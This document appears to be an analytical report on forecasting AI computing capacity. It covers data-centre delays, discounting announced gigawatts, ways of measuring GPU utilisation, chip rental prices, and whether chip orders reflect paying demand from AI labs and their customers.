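The effect on global computing power is much smaller than the effect on Loughton. The 23,040 chips are about 1.4% of the 1.62 million that Nvidia sold in one quarter, according to the earlier estimate. Microsoft can use its chips elsewhere, and Ingham reports that it has agreements with Nscale worth $44 billion. A cancelled site reduces global compute only if its chips can't be used at another site. That becomes more likely when many sites are late at once, and the chips may then sit in warehouses.

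### The slowest part sets the date

Developers can arrange the building, the electrical equipment and the grid connection at the same time. The project then finishes when the slowest of them does:

finish date = the latest of the dates for grid power, equipment, building and chips

For *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, Anthony (2026) interviewed an executive at the chip company SambaNova, who said power and cooling equipment takes 18 to 24 months to arrive. SambaNova sells chips that fit into older buildings, so it benefits if customers think new buildings take too long. But the industry also told Ofgem that developers often have to order transformers and switchgear well before construction.

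Suppose a developer orders equipment and clears land in January 2027. If construction takes 16 months, as it did at New Carlisle and Abilene, the building could be ready in May 2028. But the equipment would arrive between July 2028 and January 2029, so the data centre couldn't open until then. If the grid connection isn't ready until 2030, faster equipment deliveries won't make the data centre open any sooner.

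Sixteen months is shorter than the quoted equipment lead time, so the owners of New Carlisle and Abilene probably ordered equipment before clearing the land, or got it faster than most buyers can now. An equipment order can therefore be evidence of a serious project before satellite images show any work on the site.

A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating power on site, often with gas turbines, but it then has to obtain the turbines. Nexithon Technologies reports that requests to connect new gas power plants to US grids rose 86% in 2025, to 253 gigawatts. Data centre developers therefore probably face more competition for turbines.

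Shortages of memory and chip packaging, the process of joining a processor and its memory into one unit, limit how many chips the world can make. They therefore affect the forecast differently from a late transformer, which holds up one site. The International Energy Agency lists both shortages among the limits on data centre growth, along with grid delays and scarce power equipment. A new customer may also wait much longer than the two to three months of manufacturing, since Nvidia's supply commitments suggest that much of the capacity is already taken.

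Stored chips help show whether power or equipment is delaying a project. Amazon had racks waiting for electricity, so power was the limit at those sites, and more memory wouldn't have brought them online sooner. A powered building waiting for servers would suggest an equipment shortage.

### Discounting 10 gigawatts of announcements

The following example starts at the end of 2026 with 10 gigawatts of announced facility power. The 13% comes from the power plant record, and the four-month delay is close to the average for the sites in Epoch AI's forecast that reached 1 gigawatt. The other probabilities and delays are assumptions that a forecaster should replace when better evidence appears.

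| Gates passed | Announced | Due | Chance of completion | Delay | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation energised, building nearly finished | 1 GW | Mid-2027 | 95% | 4 months | 0.95 GW |
| Firm grid agreement, equipment and tenant | 2 GW | 2028 | 80% | 1 year | 1.60 GW |
| Tenant, but no firm grid agreement | 3 GW | 2028 | 40% | 2 years | 1.20 GW |
| Land and a connection request | 4 GW | 2029 | 13% | 2 years | 0.52 GW |

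Multiplying each capacity by its chance of completion gives 4.27 gigawatts in total. The delays determine when it arrives.

| End of year | Announced by then | Expected by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 GW | 0.95 GW |
| 2028 | 6 GW | 0.95 GW |
| 2029 | 10 GW | 2.55 GW |
| 2030 | 10 GW | 3.75 GW |
| 2031 | 10 GW | 4.27 GW |

At the end of 2028, forecast capacity is about 5 gigawatts below announced capacity. Late projects account for 2.8 gigawatts of the gap and cancellations for the rest. By 2031 the whole gap comes from cancellations. Someone who checked announcements only in 2028 would therefore greatly overestimate the eventual cancellation rate.

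The chance of completing a project is harder to estimate than the table suggests, because its gates depend on each other. Suppose power has an 80% chance of arriving on time and the tenant has an 80% chance of staying. Multiplying these gives a 64% chance of passing both gates. But if the tenant leaves only when the power is late, as may have happened at Loughton, the chance is 80%. Each probability in the multiplication must assume that the project has passed the earlier gates.

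Risks that affect several projects at once can leave the expected total unchanged while making the range of likely totals much wider. If the 10 gigawatts consists of 20 independent projects of 500 megawatts each, there is just over a 90% chance that between 3 and 5.5 gigawatts will eventually be built.

Now suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, grid upgrades finish on time and credit stays cheap, and the chances for the last three groups rise to 95%, 70% and 23%. In the other, those chances fall to 65%, 10% and 3%. Their averages are the same as before, so the expected total is still 4.27 gigawatts. But the range with just over a 90% chance of containing the actual total is now 2 to 7 gigawatts, twice as wide as before.

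The expected total is 5.9 gigawatts in the good scenario and 2.7 in the bad one, so the average of 4.27 isn't likely in either. Including more projects would barely narrow the range, because a grid problem across London or an audit of every large project in Texas would delay many of them at once.

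## Measuring how much installed chips are used

Chips that are installed and powered can still sit idle. Figures published in 2026 for how much AI chips are used range from 5% to 93%, largely because they measure different things.

### Five readings from one chip

A hypothetical chip has 100 compute units, the blocks of circuitry that do the calculations. It can perform at most 1,000 trillion operations a second and is rated at 700 watts. A customer reserves it for an hour and trains a model on it the whole time.

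| Measure | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | Reserved chip-hours ÷ available chip-hours | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% |
| Device-reported utilisation | Time with anything running on the chip ÷ total time | 60 min ÷ 60 min = 100% |
| Compute-unit activity | Average number of active units ÷ all units | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Model FLOP utilisation | Useful operations per second ÷ peak operations per second | 350 ÷ 1,000 = 35% |
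| Power draw against rating | Average power drawn ÷ rated power | 490 W ÷ 700 W = 70% |

People usually quote device-reported utilisation because Nvidia's standard monitoring tool displays it, but this figure can be very misleading. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, ran an endless loop on different numbers of an Nvidia A100's 108 compute units and found that the tool can show 100% when only one unit is working.

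Compute-unit activity corrects for that, but a unit also counts as active while it waits for data from memory. This is one reason the chip in the example has 60% of its units active but reaches only 35% of its peak speed.

Calculating model FLOP utilisation (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) doesn't require access to the chip's sensors. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 5,830 tokens a second therefore needs about 350 trillion operations a second (6 × 10 billion × 5,830). Extra operations, such as recalculating results to save memory, keep the chip busy but don't count towards this measure.

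The peak speed must be for the number format the job uses. An H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a job that reaches 35% of the 16-bit peak reaches 17.5% of the 8-bit peak, which H100-equivalents are based on.

### What researchers measured in real clusters

Sheinberg and colleagues recorded compute-unit activity every 100 milliseconds on 319 A100s at a university. Over ten days in autumn 2024, 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs. On average, only 29% of the cluster's computing capacity and 16% of its GPU memory were in use. Yet the median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs.

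Half of the jobs averaged less than 5% activity, but that doesn't mean half of the GPU time was wasted. About 14% of the jobs never used their GPU and ended within a minute, and together they took up 0.02% of the reserved time.

The same caution applies to *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), in which Zhang and Liao analysed 40 million job records that Alibaba released from clusters with several GPU models. In 52.7% of the records, the job was on a machine with enough GPUs but never finished starting up, which they call "ineffective occupancy". This figure is a share of records rather than GPU-hours, so a job that failed within a minute would count as much as one that held its GPUs for a month. When Zhang and Liao replayed the records through a simulated scheduler, jobs that never started held 43.6% of the cluster's GPUs. That is closer to a share of capacity, but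 it describes the simulation rather than how Alibaba ran its clusters.

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took readings every second from 756 GPUs in an academic cluster for 31 days in February and March 2026. They counted a GPU as "execution-idle" when a program was loaded but the GPU did almost nothing for at least five seconds. In jobs that lasted two hours or more, GPUs were execution-idle for 19.7% of the time that a program was loaded, which accounted for 10.7% of the energy. Jobs also sometimes reserved a GPU but hadn't loaded a program onto it. When those periods are included, GPUs were active for 61% of the time that jobs held them.

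Lei and colleagues also found that the cluster's GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at full rated power. Stalled chips still draw power, so this doesn't mean the GPUs worked 41.6% of the time. One GPU drew about 110 watts while its program was stalled and about 35 watts with no program loaded. Thermal images of a warm data centre therefore can't show how much computing its chips are doing.

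*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by researchers at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reports the highest figures. Four AI agents spent 104 hours improving a small language model on 32 GPUs. Jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the 3,315 available GPU-hours, but the GPUs' own readings showed that the chips were computing for only about 75%.

Both percentages are shares of all available hours. The utilisation of the allocated GPUs was therefore 75 ÷ 93, or about 81%, and this is the figure to multiply by a 93% allocation rate. Part of the loss came from reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a batch of answers and learns from their scores. GPUs that finished early were nearly idle for 155 GPU-hours while they waited for the longest answer. Starting up jobs and evaluations took about another 90 GPU-hours. Together, these two losses account for about 40% of the gap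 between 93% and 75%.

Utilisation also depends on the type of work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tracked an AI agent's GPU use on six tasks and found that pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a model, was among the tasks that kept GPUs busy most consistently. Reinforcement learning used them in short bursts. A company that shifts chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning could therefore report lower utilisation without needing fewer chips.

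### Which findings apply to commercial fleets

The percentages from the two academic clusters probably don't apply to large AI companies. Academic clusters run many short experiments and debugging sessions, and 95% of the jobs Sheinberg and colleagues recorded were single-GPU jobs. Only 96 of the 756 GPUs Lei and colleagues monitored were A100s, H100s or B200s, the kinds AI companies buy in bulk.

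Athanor's figures come from a company, but they cover only one project, whose software was designed to keep several experiments running at once. A whole fleet with many users would probably have lower utilisation. Alibaba's commercial records show that jobs failing to start is also a problem outside universities, but not how much GPU time it wastes.

The execution-idle problem seems to carry over. Lei and colleagues tested this on their own GPUs by replaying the timing and length of real requests to services from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Azure. Execution-idle time accounted for between 7% and 65% of the energy used, depending on the set of requests. The test used a fixed number of GPUs, so a company that reassigns GPUs during quiet hours should waste less.

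Zhang and Liao cite a review that found typical utilisation of 25% to 50% across commercial clusters at Alibaba, Microsoft, SenseTime and others. None of these studies measured the main training fleet of a leading AI laboratory.

### "95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle"

TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* is an opinion article by a strategist at io.net. It argues for networks that rent out idle GPUs, which is io.net's business.

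The 5% average GPU use mentioned earlier comes from Cast AI's *kubernetes optimization report* (2026) and applies to clusters running Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many servers. According to Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*, the sample covered about 23,000 clusters, all on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's clouds.

Cast AI sells software that reduces this kind of waste, and it took the measurements before the clusters' owners switched the software on. Companies with well-run clusters have less reason to become its customers, so the sample probably understates utilisation across all companies.

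An average of 5% could mean that 95% of the GPUs sit idle, or that every GPU works only 5% of the time.

Cast AI's 5% could also depend on whether it averaged across clusters or across GPUs. Its description, an average "across the clusters we analyzed", could mean either. One cluster of 136 H200s reached 49%. If a sample contained that cluster and nine others that each had four GPUs and reached 1%, the average across the ten clusters would be 5.8%, but the average across all 172 GPUs would be 39%.

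Even within the report, "GPU utilization" has more than one meaning. In an example where several programs share each GPU, utilization rises from about 100% to between 200% and 300%. A GPU can't be busy more than 100% of the time, so this figure is probably the number of GPUs that programs requested divided by the number provided.

Cast AI's 5% figure suggests that many ordinary companies use their GPUs inefficiently. It doesn't support the TechRadar article's argument that OpenAI and other leading AI companies are hoarding GPUs they barely use, because Cast AI's data don't cover those companies' training fleets.

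### "60% of data centre power does AI work"

In October 2026, a news article by Cawley (2026) ran under the headline *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. Nvidia had made a more cautious version of this claim in a blog post. *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* says that cooling and losses in the racks "can mean" that only about 60% of the electricity from the grid turns into useful AI work.

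This is a share of electricity, not of chips or chip time. A data centre could keep every chip busy all day and still use a lot of power for cooling. Epoch AI usually uses a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2 to 1.4, which means only 71% to 83% of a site's electricity reaches the computing equipment.

Failures account for some of the rest. Cawley's headline attributes 10% of power use to failures and restarts, but this loss varies between operators. CoreWeave's *What Comes Next* claims that up to 98% of training time on its cloud is productive. Both companies have something to sell, since CoreWeave rents out GPUs and Nvidia's post then promotes DSX MaxLPS, its system for managing a site's power.

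A forecaster who has converted a site's power into a number of chips shouldn't then multiply the result by 60%. The conversion has already removed the power for cooling, so multiplying by 60% would subtract it twice.

Nvidia's system could make that conversion less accurate, though. Data centres usually reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum, which racks rarely do. Nvidia claims that shifting the unused power between racks, together with more efficient cooling, lets a site hold up to 40% more GPUs.

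At a conference in August, Nvidia said that a 100-megawatt site could hold 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026). Each rack of 72 has a maximum rating of 227 kilowatts, so 40,000 GPUs could draw 126 megawatts before any cooling. Dividing the site's 100 megawatts by the racks' maximum rating gives about 31,700 GPUs, a fifth too few. Estimates of chip numbers from satellite images may therefore be too low if many sites adopt DSX MaxLPS. Estimates of computing power would be less affected, because GPUs that get less electricity run more slowly.

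### Why low utilisation doesn't prove low demand

The cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied had long queues, so its low utilisation reflected poor sharing rather than low demand. Users received whole GPUs even if they needed only part of one. The running times they requested were wrong by more than a factor of two for about 80% of jobs, which made scheduling harder.

In commercial services, the gap often comes from peaks in demand. Suppose a chatbot needs 1,000 chips at its busiest hour but only 400 on average. Its utilisation is 40%, but if its owner gave up half the chips, the chatbot would have to turn users away every day. If use grew by 10% with the same daily pattern, the owner would need 100 more chips and utilisation would still be 40%. Cast AI found that GPU use varied widely within the day and between weekdays and weekends.

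Companies also hold on to GPUs they aren't using because they fear they won't get them back, so low utilisation may be partly a result of the shortage. Laurent Gil, Cast AI's president, thinks this hoarding makes the shortage worse, since no one else can use the idle GPUs.

Failures also leave chips idle. When one chip fails in a large training job, the others may have to wait while the job restarts from its last saved point. Operators also keep spare chips ready for such failures. Even on Athanor's 32 GPUs, the agents lost a server three times in just over four days.

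Memory can also limit how much of a chip is used. A language model may fill a chip's memory and leave no room for a second job, even if most of the compute units are idle. When a model generates text one token at a time, the compute units often wait much of the time for data from memory. Such a chip has low model FLOP utilisation but no spare capacity that another customer could easily use. In the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, memory was rarely the limit, as only 5% of jobs ever filled three quarters of it.

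### Why high allocation doesn't prove need

A reserved chip may do no work, even though a cloud company would count the reserved hours as sold. In the same cluster, 2.8% of reserved GPU time went to jobs that never used their GPU, and most of that time was in jobs that ran for more than eight hours.

Busy chips may be doing unnecessary work. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) tested AI agents on research tasks using simulated GPUs, which replay the timing and results of real training runs. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine optimisers, the methods that adjust a model during training. It could have ruled out eight of them within their first half hour, but it completed all 50 available runs. This took 19 hours instead of 4, and the GPUs were busy 93% of the time.

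Across eight AI models, 52% of GPU time went to work that the answer needed, 22% went to work it didn't need, and 26% was idle. So the GPUs were busy 74% of the time, but about 30% of that time went to unnecessary work. The researchers chose tasks that brought out this kind of waste, so there is probably less of it in research in general.

They also found that telling agents to keep every GPU busy increased the share of unneeded work from 21% to 26%. A company that rewards its staff or agents for high utilisation could get the same result. Its utilisation figures would improve, and it might buy more chips, without getting any more useful research done.

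### More compute from the same chips

If a company has a million running chips and raises their average utilisation from 40% to 50%, the work they do rises from the equivalent of 400,000 fully used chips to 500,000:

50% ÷ 40% = 1.25

That is 25% more compute with no new chips. Total capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, so new deliveries would take a little under three months to add as much.

Higher utilisation matters less for long-range forecasts because a company can't keep raising it. Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would multiply compute by 2.5, slightly less than one year of growth at the current rate, and no company could run every chip all the time.

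Some of the gain could come from better scheduling. In a simulation, Zhang and Liao predicted which jobs would start successfully and scheduled those first. The share of GPUs held by jobs that never started fell from 43.6% to 27.2%, which freed about a sixth of the cluster. Pakhomov and colleagues made agents plan their experiments and stop runs they no longer needed, which cut the extra time the agents took to reach an answer by more than 80%.

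Other improvements have drawbacks for users. Lei and colleagues saved energy by concentrating requests on fewer GPUs so that the rest could stay fully idle, but this made responses substantially slower. A company whose customers expect quick answers may therefore choose to leave some capacity unused.

Better software can also increase output without changing device-reported utilisation. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says in a blog post that software improvements raised their performance per watt on DeepSeek V4, a Chinese language model, by up to five times in a single month, which is a best-case figure. A chip that was already busy all the time would have shown 100% utilisation both before and after the improvement, so device-reported utilisation alone can't show how much AI work a fleet is doing.

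## Judging whether orders reflect paying demand

How busy a company's chips are doesn't explain why it keeps ordering more. It may have customers waiting for chips that it can't yet power. It may be stockpiling chips for customers it expects later. Or it may be double ordering, which means ordering more than it needs, or from several suppliers at once, because it expects to receive less than it asks for.

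| Evidence | Customers are waiting | Stockpiling | Double ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental prices | High until more sites get power | High at first, lower if the expected use doesn't come | High in the shortage, then a sudden fall as deliveries catch up |
| Rationing | Clouds turn away customers who have work to run now | Companies hold capacity for their own later use | Long waiting lists, with the same customers on several |
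| Contract terms | Buyers prepay and accept penalties | Buyers commit to more than they can use now | Buyers insist on being able to cancel |
| Cancellations | Few, and another customer takes the place | Few at first, then buyers resell what they don't need | Many within a few months |
| Stored chips | Only where power is late | Also where sites have power to spare | Few at first, then a surplus at buyers and vendors |

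All three explanations predict high rental prices during a shortage, so prices alone can't distinguish between them. Cancellations and resales distinguish them better, but that evidence arrives late. The explanations can also be true at the same time. A cloud company may have customers waiting for every chip it can run this year and still be buying too many for 2028.

### Rental prices in 2026

Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* lists rental prices on 21 November 2026 of $3.10 an hour for an H100 and $6.94 for a B200. If a B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, it cost $2.78 an hour per H100-equivalent, so customers were paying more for the same computing power on the H100, a chip released in 2022. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, explains that companies turned to H100s because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips.

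Prices fell until late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* dates the low point for one-year H100 contracts to October 2025. The table also uses an index from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, as reported by Tunguz and 정. The row for completed rentals comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Chip | Measure | From | To | Change |
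|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| H100 | Ornn index | $2.69, early August 2026 | $3.28, 7 September 2026 | +22% |
| H100 | Completed rentals | $2.62, mid-September 2026 | $2.74, 16 October 2026 | +5% |
| B200 | Ornn index | $2.31, early March 2026 | $4.95, April 2026 | +114% |
| B200 | Ornn index | $4.95, April 2026 | $6.75, 7 September 2026 | +36% |

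A forecaster should follow one price measure over time rather than mix several. In the same week that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74, the median advertised price was $3.53. Posted prices can also fail to reflect a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a composite H100 price that stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from November 2025 to March 2026, while the one-year contract price rose by more than a third. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so the shortage affected availability instead, and on-demand H100s had sold out by February.

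Prices for longer contracts hint at how long buyers and sellers expect the shortage to last. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that the spot price of a B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026, while 12-month contracts rose 22% and 24-month contracts 14%. If the two contracts had the same hourly price in May, a 22% rise for the first year and an average rise of 14% over both years imply a rise of only 6% for the second year (2 × 14 − 22). Most of the increase would then fade after a year, presumably because more chips will be running. In April, by contrast, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure future capacity.

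AI companies release models so often that almost any jump in B200 prices will be close to a release. Tunguz notes that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump, but this is weak evidence that people rent chips to use new models.

### How stored chips raise the price of running ones

A high rental price shows that running chips are scarce, but not that buyers have ordered the right number, because chips stored in warehouses can't be rented out, which helps to keep the price up.

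In a hypothetical market, companies have bought a million chips, but only 700,000 are running because the other 300,000 are waiting for electricity. Customers would rent 700,000 chips at $6 an hour, 850,000 at $4 or a million at $2.50, so the price is $6 now and will fall to $2.50 when all the chips are running. If owners need $3.50 an hour to cover their costs, they have already bought too many, even though customers are paying $6 today.

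High prices can also lead to more orders. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds that saw supply tighten and rushed to buy hardware before prices rose, which tightened supply further. Server makers also raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. The price rise in early 2026 therefore came partly from chips that nobody installed and only partly from new customers.

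### Rationing at Microsoft and elsewhere

Microsoft executives told Business Insider in July 2026 that a compute shortage had led the company to serve Copilot, its own AI assistant, before Azure customers, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (The Business Index, 2026) reports that by September Microsoft had admitted turning away paying customers for lack of capacity. A company has less reason to admit that it sent customers to competitors than to boast of high demand.

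Smaller customers have had the most trouble renting GPUs. The Information reported that Microsoft and other clouds were diverting GPUs to their internal teams and biggest customers, which left startups competing for the remaining servers at higher prices. The venture capital firm General Catalyst was worried enough about the shortage to survey founders about their access to compute. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, a small order, and half the providers it asked had nothing left. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself, so it knows the market first-hand but also profits when the market is active.

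This is the best evidence that customers are waiting, though it probably overstates how many. A startup that asks four clouds for the same 64 chips appears on four waiting lists. Customers who had on-demand chips in spring 2026 refused to give them back, and some rented out parts of their clusters, so customers who didn't need all their chips were holding some of the missing capacity. Microsoft's choice to favour Copilot when allocating chips shows that Azure's customers wanted more than was left over, but not that Copilot's users needed everything they got.

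Stanciuc adds that Microsoft raised its cloud sales quotas by 30% while it was short of compute. Salespeople can meet such quotas by selling capacity that doesn't exist yet, which would increase the order backlog without putting any more chips into use.

### Who was using the chips at the end of 2025

Another way to test the orders is to add up the chips known users had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

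| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| Total | 6.1 million | |

The total is about 41% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that vendors had delivered by late 2025. If the five errors are independent, it is probably between 5.2 million and 7.5 million, or 35% to 50% of deliveries.

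The dates don't quite match, however, because Epoch AI published the 15 million figure in November, so it can't include the whole year. If it covers deliveries to the end of September and the total was growing 2.6-fold a year, vendors had delivered about 19 million chips by the end of December, and the five labs were using 32% of them. But the newest chips were probably not running yet. If chips take three months to deploy, those running in December were the ones delivered by September, and the labs' share of running chips is 41% again.

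That leaves about 13 million H100-equivalents, and there are many places they could be:

- Google and Meta use chips for AI work outside their frontier labs, and Google rents many to cloud customers.
- Microsoft needs chips for Copilot, and every cloud company rents chips to startups and ordinary businesses.
- Chinese companies, smaller AI developers, governments and universities have chips of their own.
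- Some chips were with server assemblers, in warehouses or in data centres that weren't ready.

The number available to users outside the five labs depends on the deployment lag. With a lag of three months, about 4 million of the 13 million weren't running, which leaves 9 million for those users. With a lag of nine months, nearly 10 million weren't running, which leaves only about 3 million. That seems too few, so the shorter end of the three-to-nine-month range is more likely. The longer end remains possible because nobody has published a good count of the other users.

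A lab can keep its chips busy without serving paying customers. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, but Epoch AI estimates that only about half of what it used in 2025 ran its products, while the rest went to research and training. OpenAI had to pay for that half too, but whether customers would ever cover the cost depended on models that didn't exist yet.

### SpaceX as a landlord

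SpaceX now rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI models. This could mean that SpaceX built more than it needed, that its rivals were so short of chips that they would pay a competitor for them, or both. A forecast of global demand concerns the whole industry rather than one company, so it matters more that other labs rented the chips SpaceX could spare.

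In November 2026 the arrangement began to look less one-sided. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls SpaceX the "first canary" of a glut, because Anthropic had handed back some chips and SpaceX had cut the rent it charges for Blackwells from $15.50 to about $11. The new rent is still 59% above Silicon Data's price for a B200, although SpaceX's chips may be worth more because they come in large connected clusters. Anthropic might simply have dropped its most expensive capacity once it had cheaper chips elsewhere. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, reports that the deal lets Anthropic leave at ninety days' notice after an initial period, which would have made this easy.

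Parekh also suggests that new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips could free more capacity for American labs. Chip rental prices would then fall without a drop in the number of people using AI, though the chips' owners would lose demand from Chinese customers.

### What end users pay

Orders for chips ultimately depend on what people and businesses pay for AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Two months is a short time, but at the threefold annual growth the company had been close to, revenue would have risen 20% over that period, to about $60 billion.

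In September many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The correction to $50 billion therefore doesn't mean that customers left, but comparing that figure with Anthropic's revenue will make OpenAI look too small.

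The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI's costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, of which customers paid a little under half and investors covered the rest.

The evidence of paying demand is stronger for the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is $12.5 billion a quarter if OpenAI spreads it evenly. If half still goes to research, serving users takes about $6 billion of compute a quarter, well below the $10 billion a quarter that users pay. On these rough numbers, users' payments can cover the compute they use, but the research half depends on investors being willing to keep funding it.

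Anthropic's revenue was growing even faster in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Some of OpenAI's pause could come from customers switching to a competitor, which would shift demand for chips between companies without reducing it.

But businesses may also be spending more carefully. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, says in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) that the companies using AI the most "are also slowing down their spend the most". He thinks they have learned to get a lot done with cheap models.

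### When each task gets cheaper

Between 14 and 21 November 2026, the average price of a million tokens in Silicon Data's index fell from $0.79 to $0.65. A price drop like this can increase or reduce demand for chips, depending on how users respond and why the price fell.

Suppose the price of a task falls to a fraction *k* of what it was, and the number of tasks changes by a factor of

k^(−e)

where *e*, the price elasticity, measures how strongly users respond. The table shows what happens when the price halves.

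| Why the price halved | Users' response | Tasks | Chip time | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task needs half the chip time | Weak (e = 0.5) | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Each task needs half the chip time | Strong (e = 1.5) | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| AI companies cut their margins | Weak (e = 0.5) | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| AI companies cut their margins | Strong (e = 1.5) | × 2.83 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |

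The second row is the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it. It holds only when the elasticity is above 1. The third row, in which users run more tasks and need more chips while spending less money, may be closer to what happened in 2026.

Phillips reports that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose, and that usage surged while growth in spending slowed sharply. He attributes the lower prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A price war would explain why chips stayed scarce as tokens got cheaper, but it can't continue for long unless someone covers the losses. Cheaper models, by contrast, usually need less chip time per task.

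Silicon Data weights its index by usage, so the index falls when users switch to cheaper models, even if no company changes its prices. The 18% drop in one week is hard to interpret without knowing which models people were using.

### What buyers have promised to pay

Many of the largest orders for computing capacity, such as Anthropic's commitment of at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, are take-or-pay contracts. The buyer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A buyer who signs two of these contracts for the same need has to pay twice, so these contracts are better evidence of expected use than orders a buyer can cancel for free. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that AI labs and startups were signing contracts for more than four years and paying over 20% in advance, which had been unusual for contracts that long.

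Buyers pay much less per hour when they commit for years, though. Cape Fear Advisors compared what data centre owners earn per megawatt. The last column of the table assumes that a megawatt of IT power runs about 410 GB300s all year.

| Length of commitment | Contract | Per megawatt a year | Per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million | About $11 |
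| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google (HSBC estimate) | $22–50 million | $6–14 |
| 3 years | Recent contracts at IREN, a neocloud | Over $20 million | Over $5.60 |
| 5 years | Nvidia renting from IREN | $18.2–18.7 million | $5.10–5.20 |
| 5 years | Nscale's average | $13.45 million | $3.70 |
| 5 years | Microsoft renting from IREN | $9.7 million | $2.70 |

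A buyer who pays $11 an hour for three months must need the chips now. Few seem willing to promise that price for five years, which is consistent with a real shortage that most people expect to end. But the gap between the top and bottom rows exaggerates the effect of contract length, because the contracts were signed at different times. Microsoft signed with IREN in November 2025, when H100 rents were near their lowest.

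Take-or-pay contracts are only as safe as the customer's ability to pay, and a few customers account for much of the total. In January 2026 Hood said that OpenAI made up about 45% of Microsoft's commercial backlog, which was then $625 billion. OpenAI's share is about $280 billion, or more than five years of its current revenue. If OpenAI couldn't raise the money, Microsoft would have a strong legal claim but no paying user for the capacity.

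Several orders may also depend on the same customer. SemiAnalysis explains that a hyperscaler often rents capacity from a neocloud and resells it to an AI lab, because lenders trust the hyperscaler more. One lab's need can then appear as three separate orders. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*, lenders rely so heavily on hyperscalers' guarantees that they would run out of projects to fund once the hyperscalers reached their limit.

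Vendors also invest in their customers. In November 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips, so the sellers' own money could fund up to half of that purchase. Nvidia has also promised to pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, and it has a contract to buy from IREN, which buys its chips. Cape Fear Advisors' figures put the price Nvidia pays IREN at nearly twice Microsoft's, but that could reflect newer chips and the later date.

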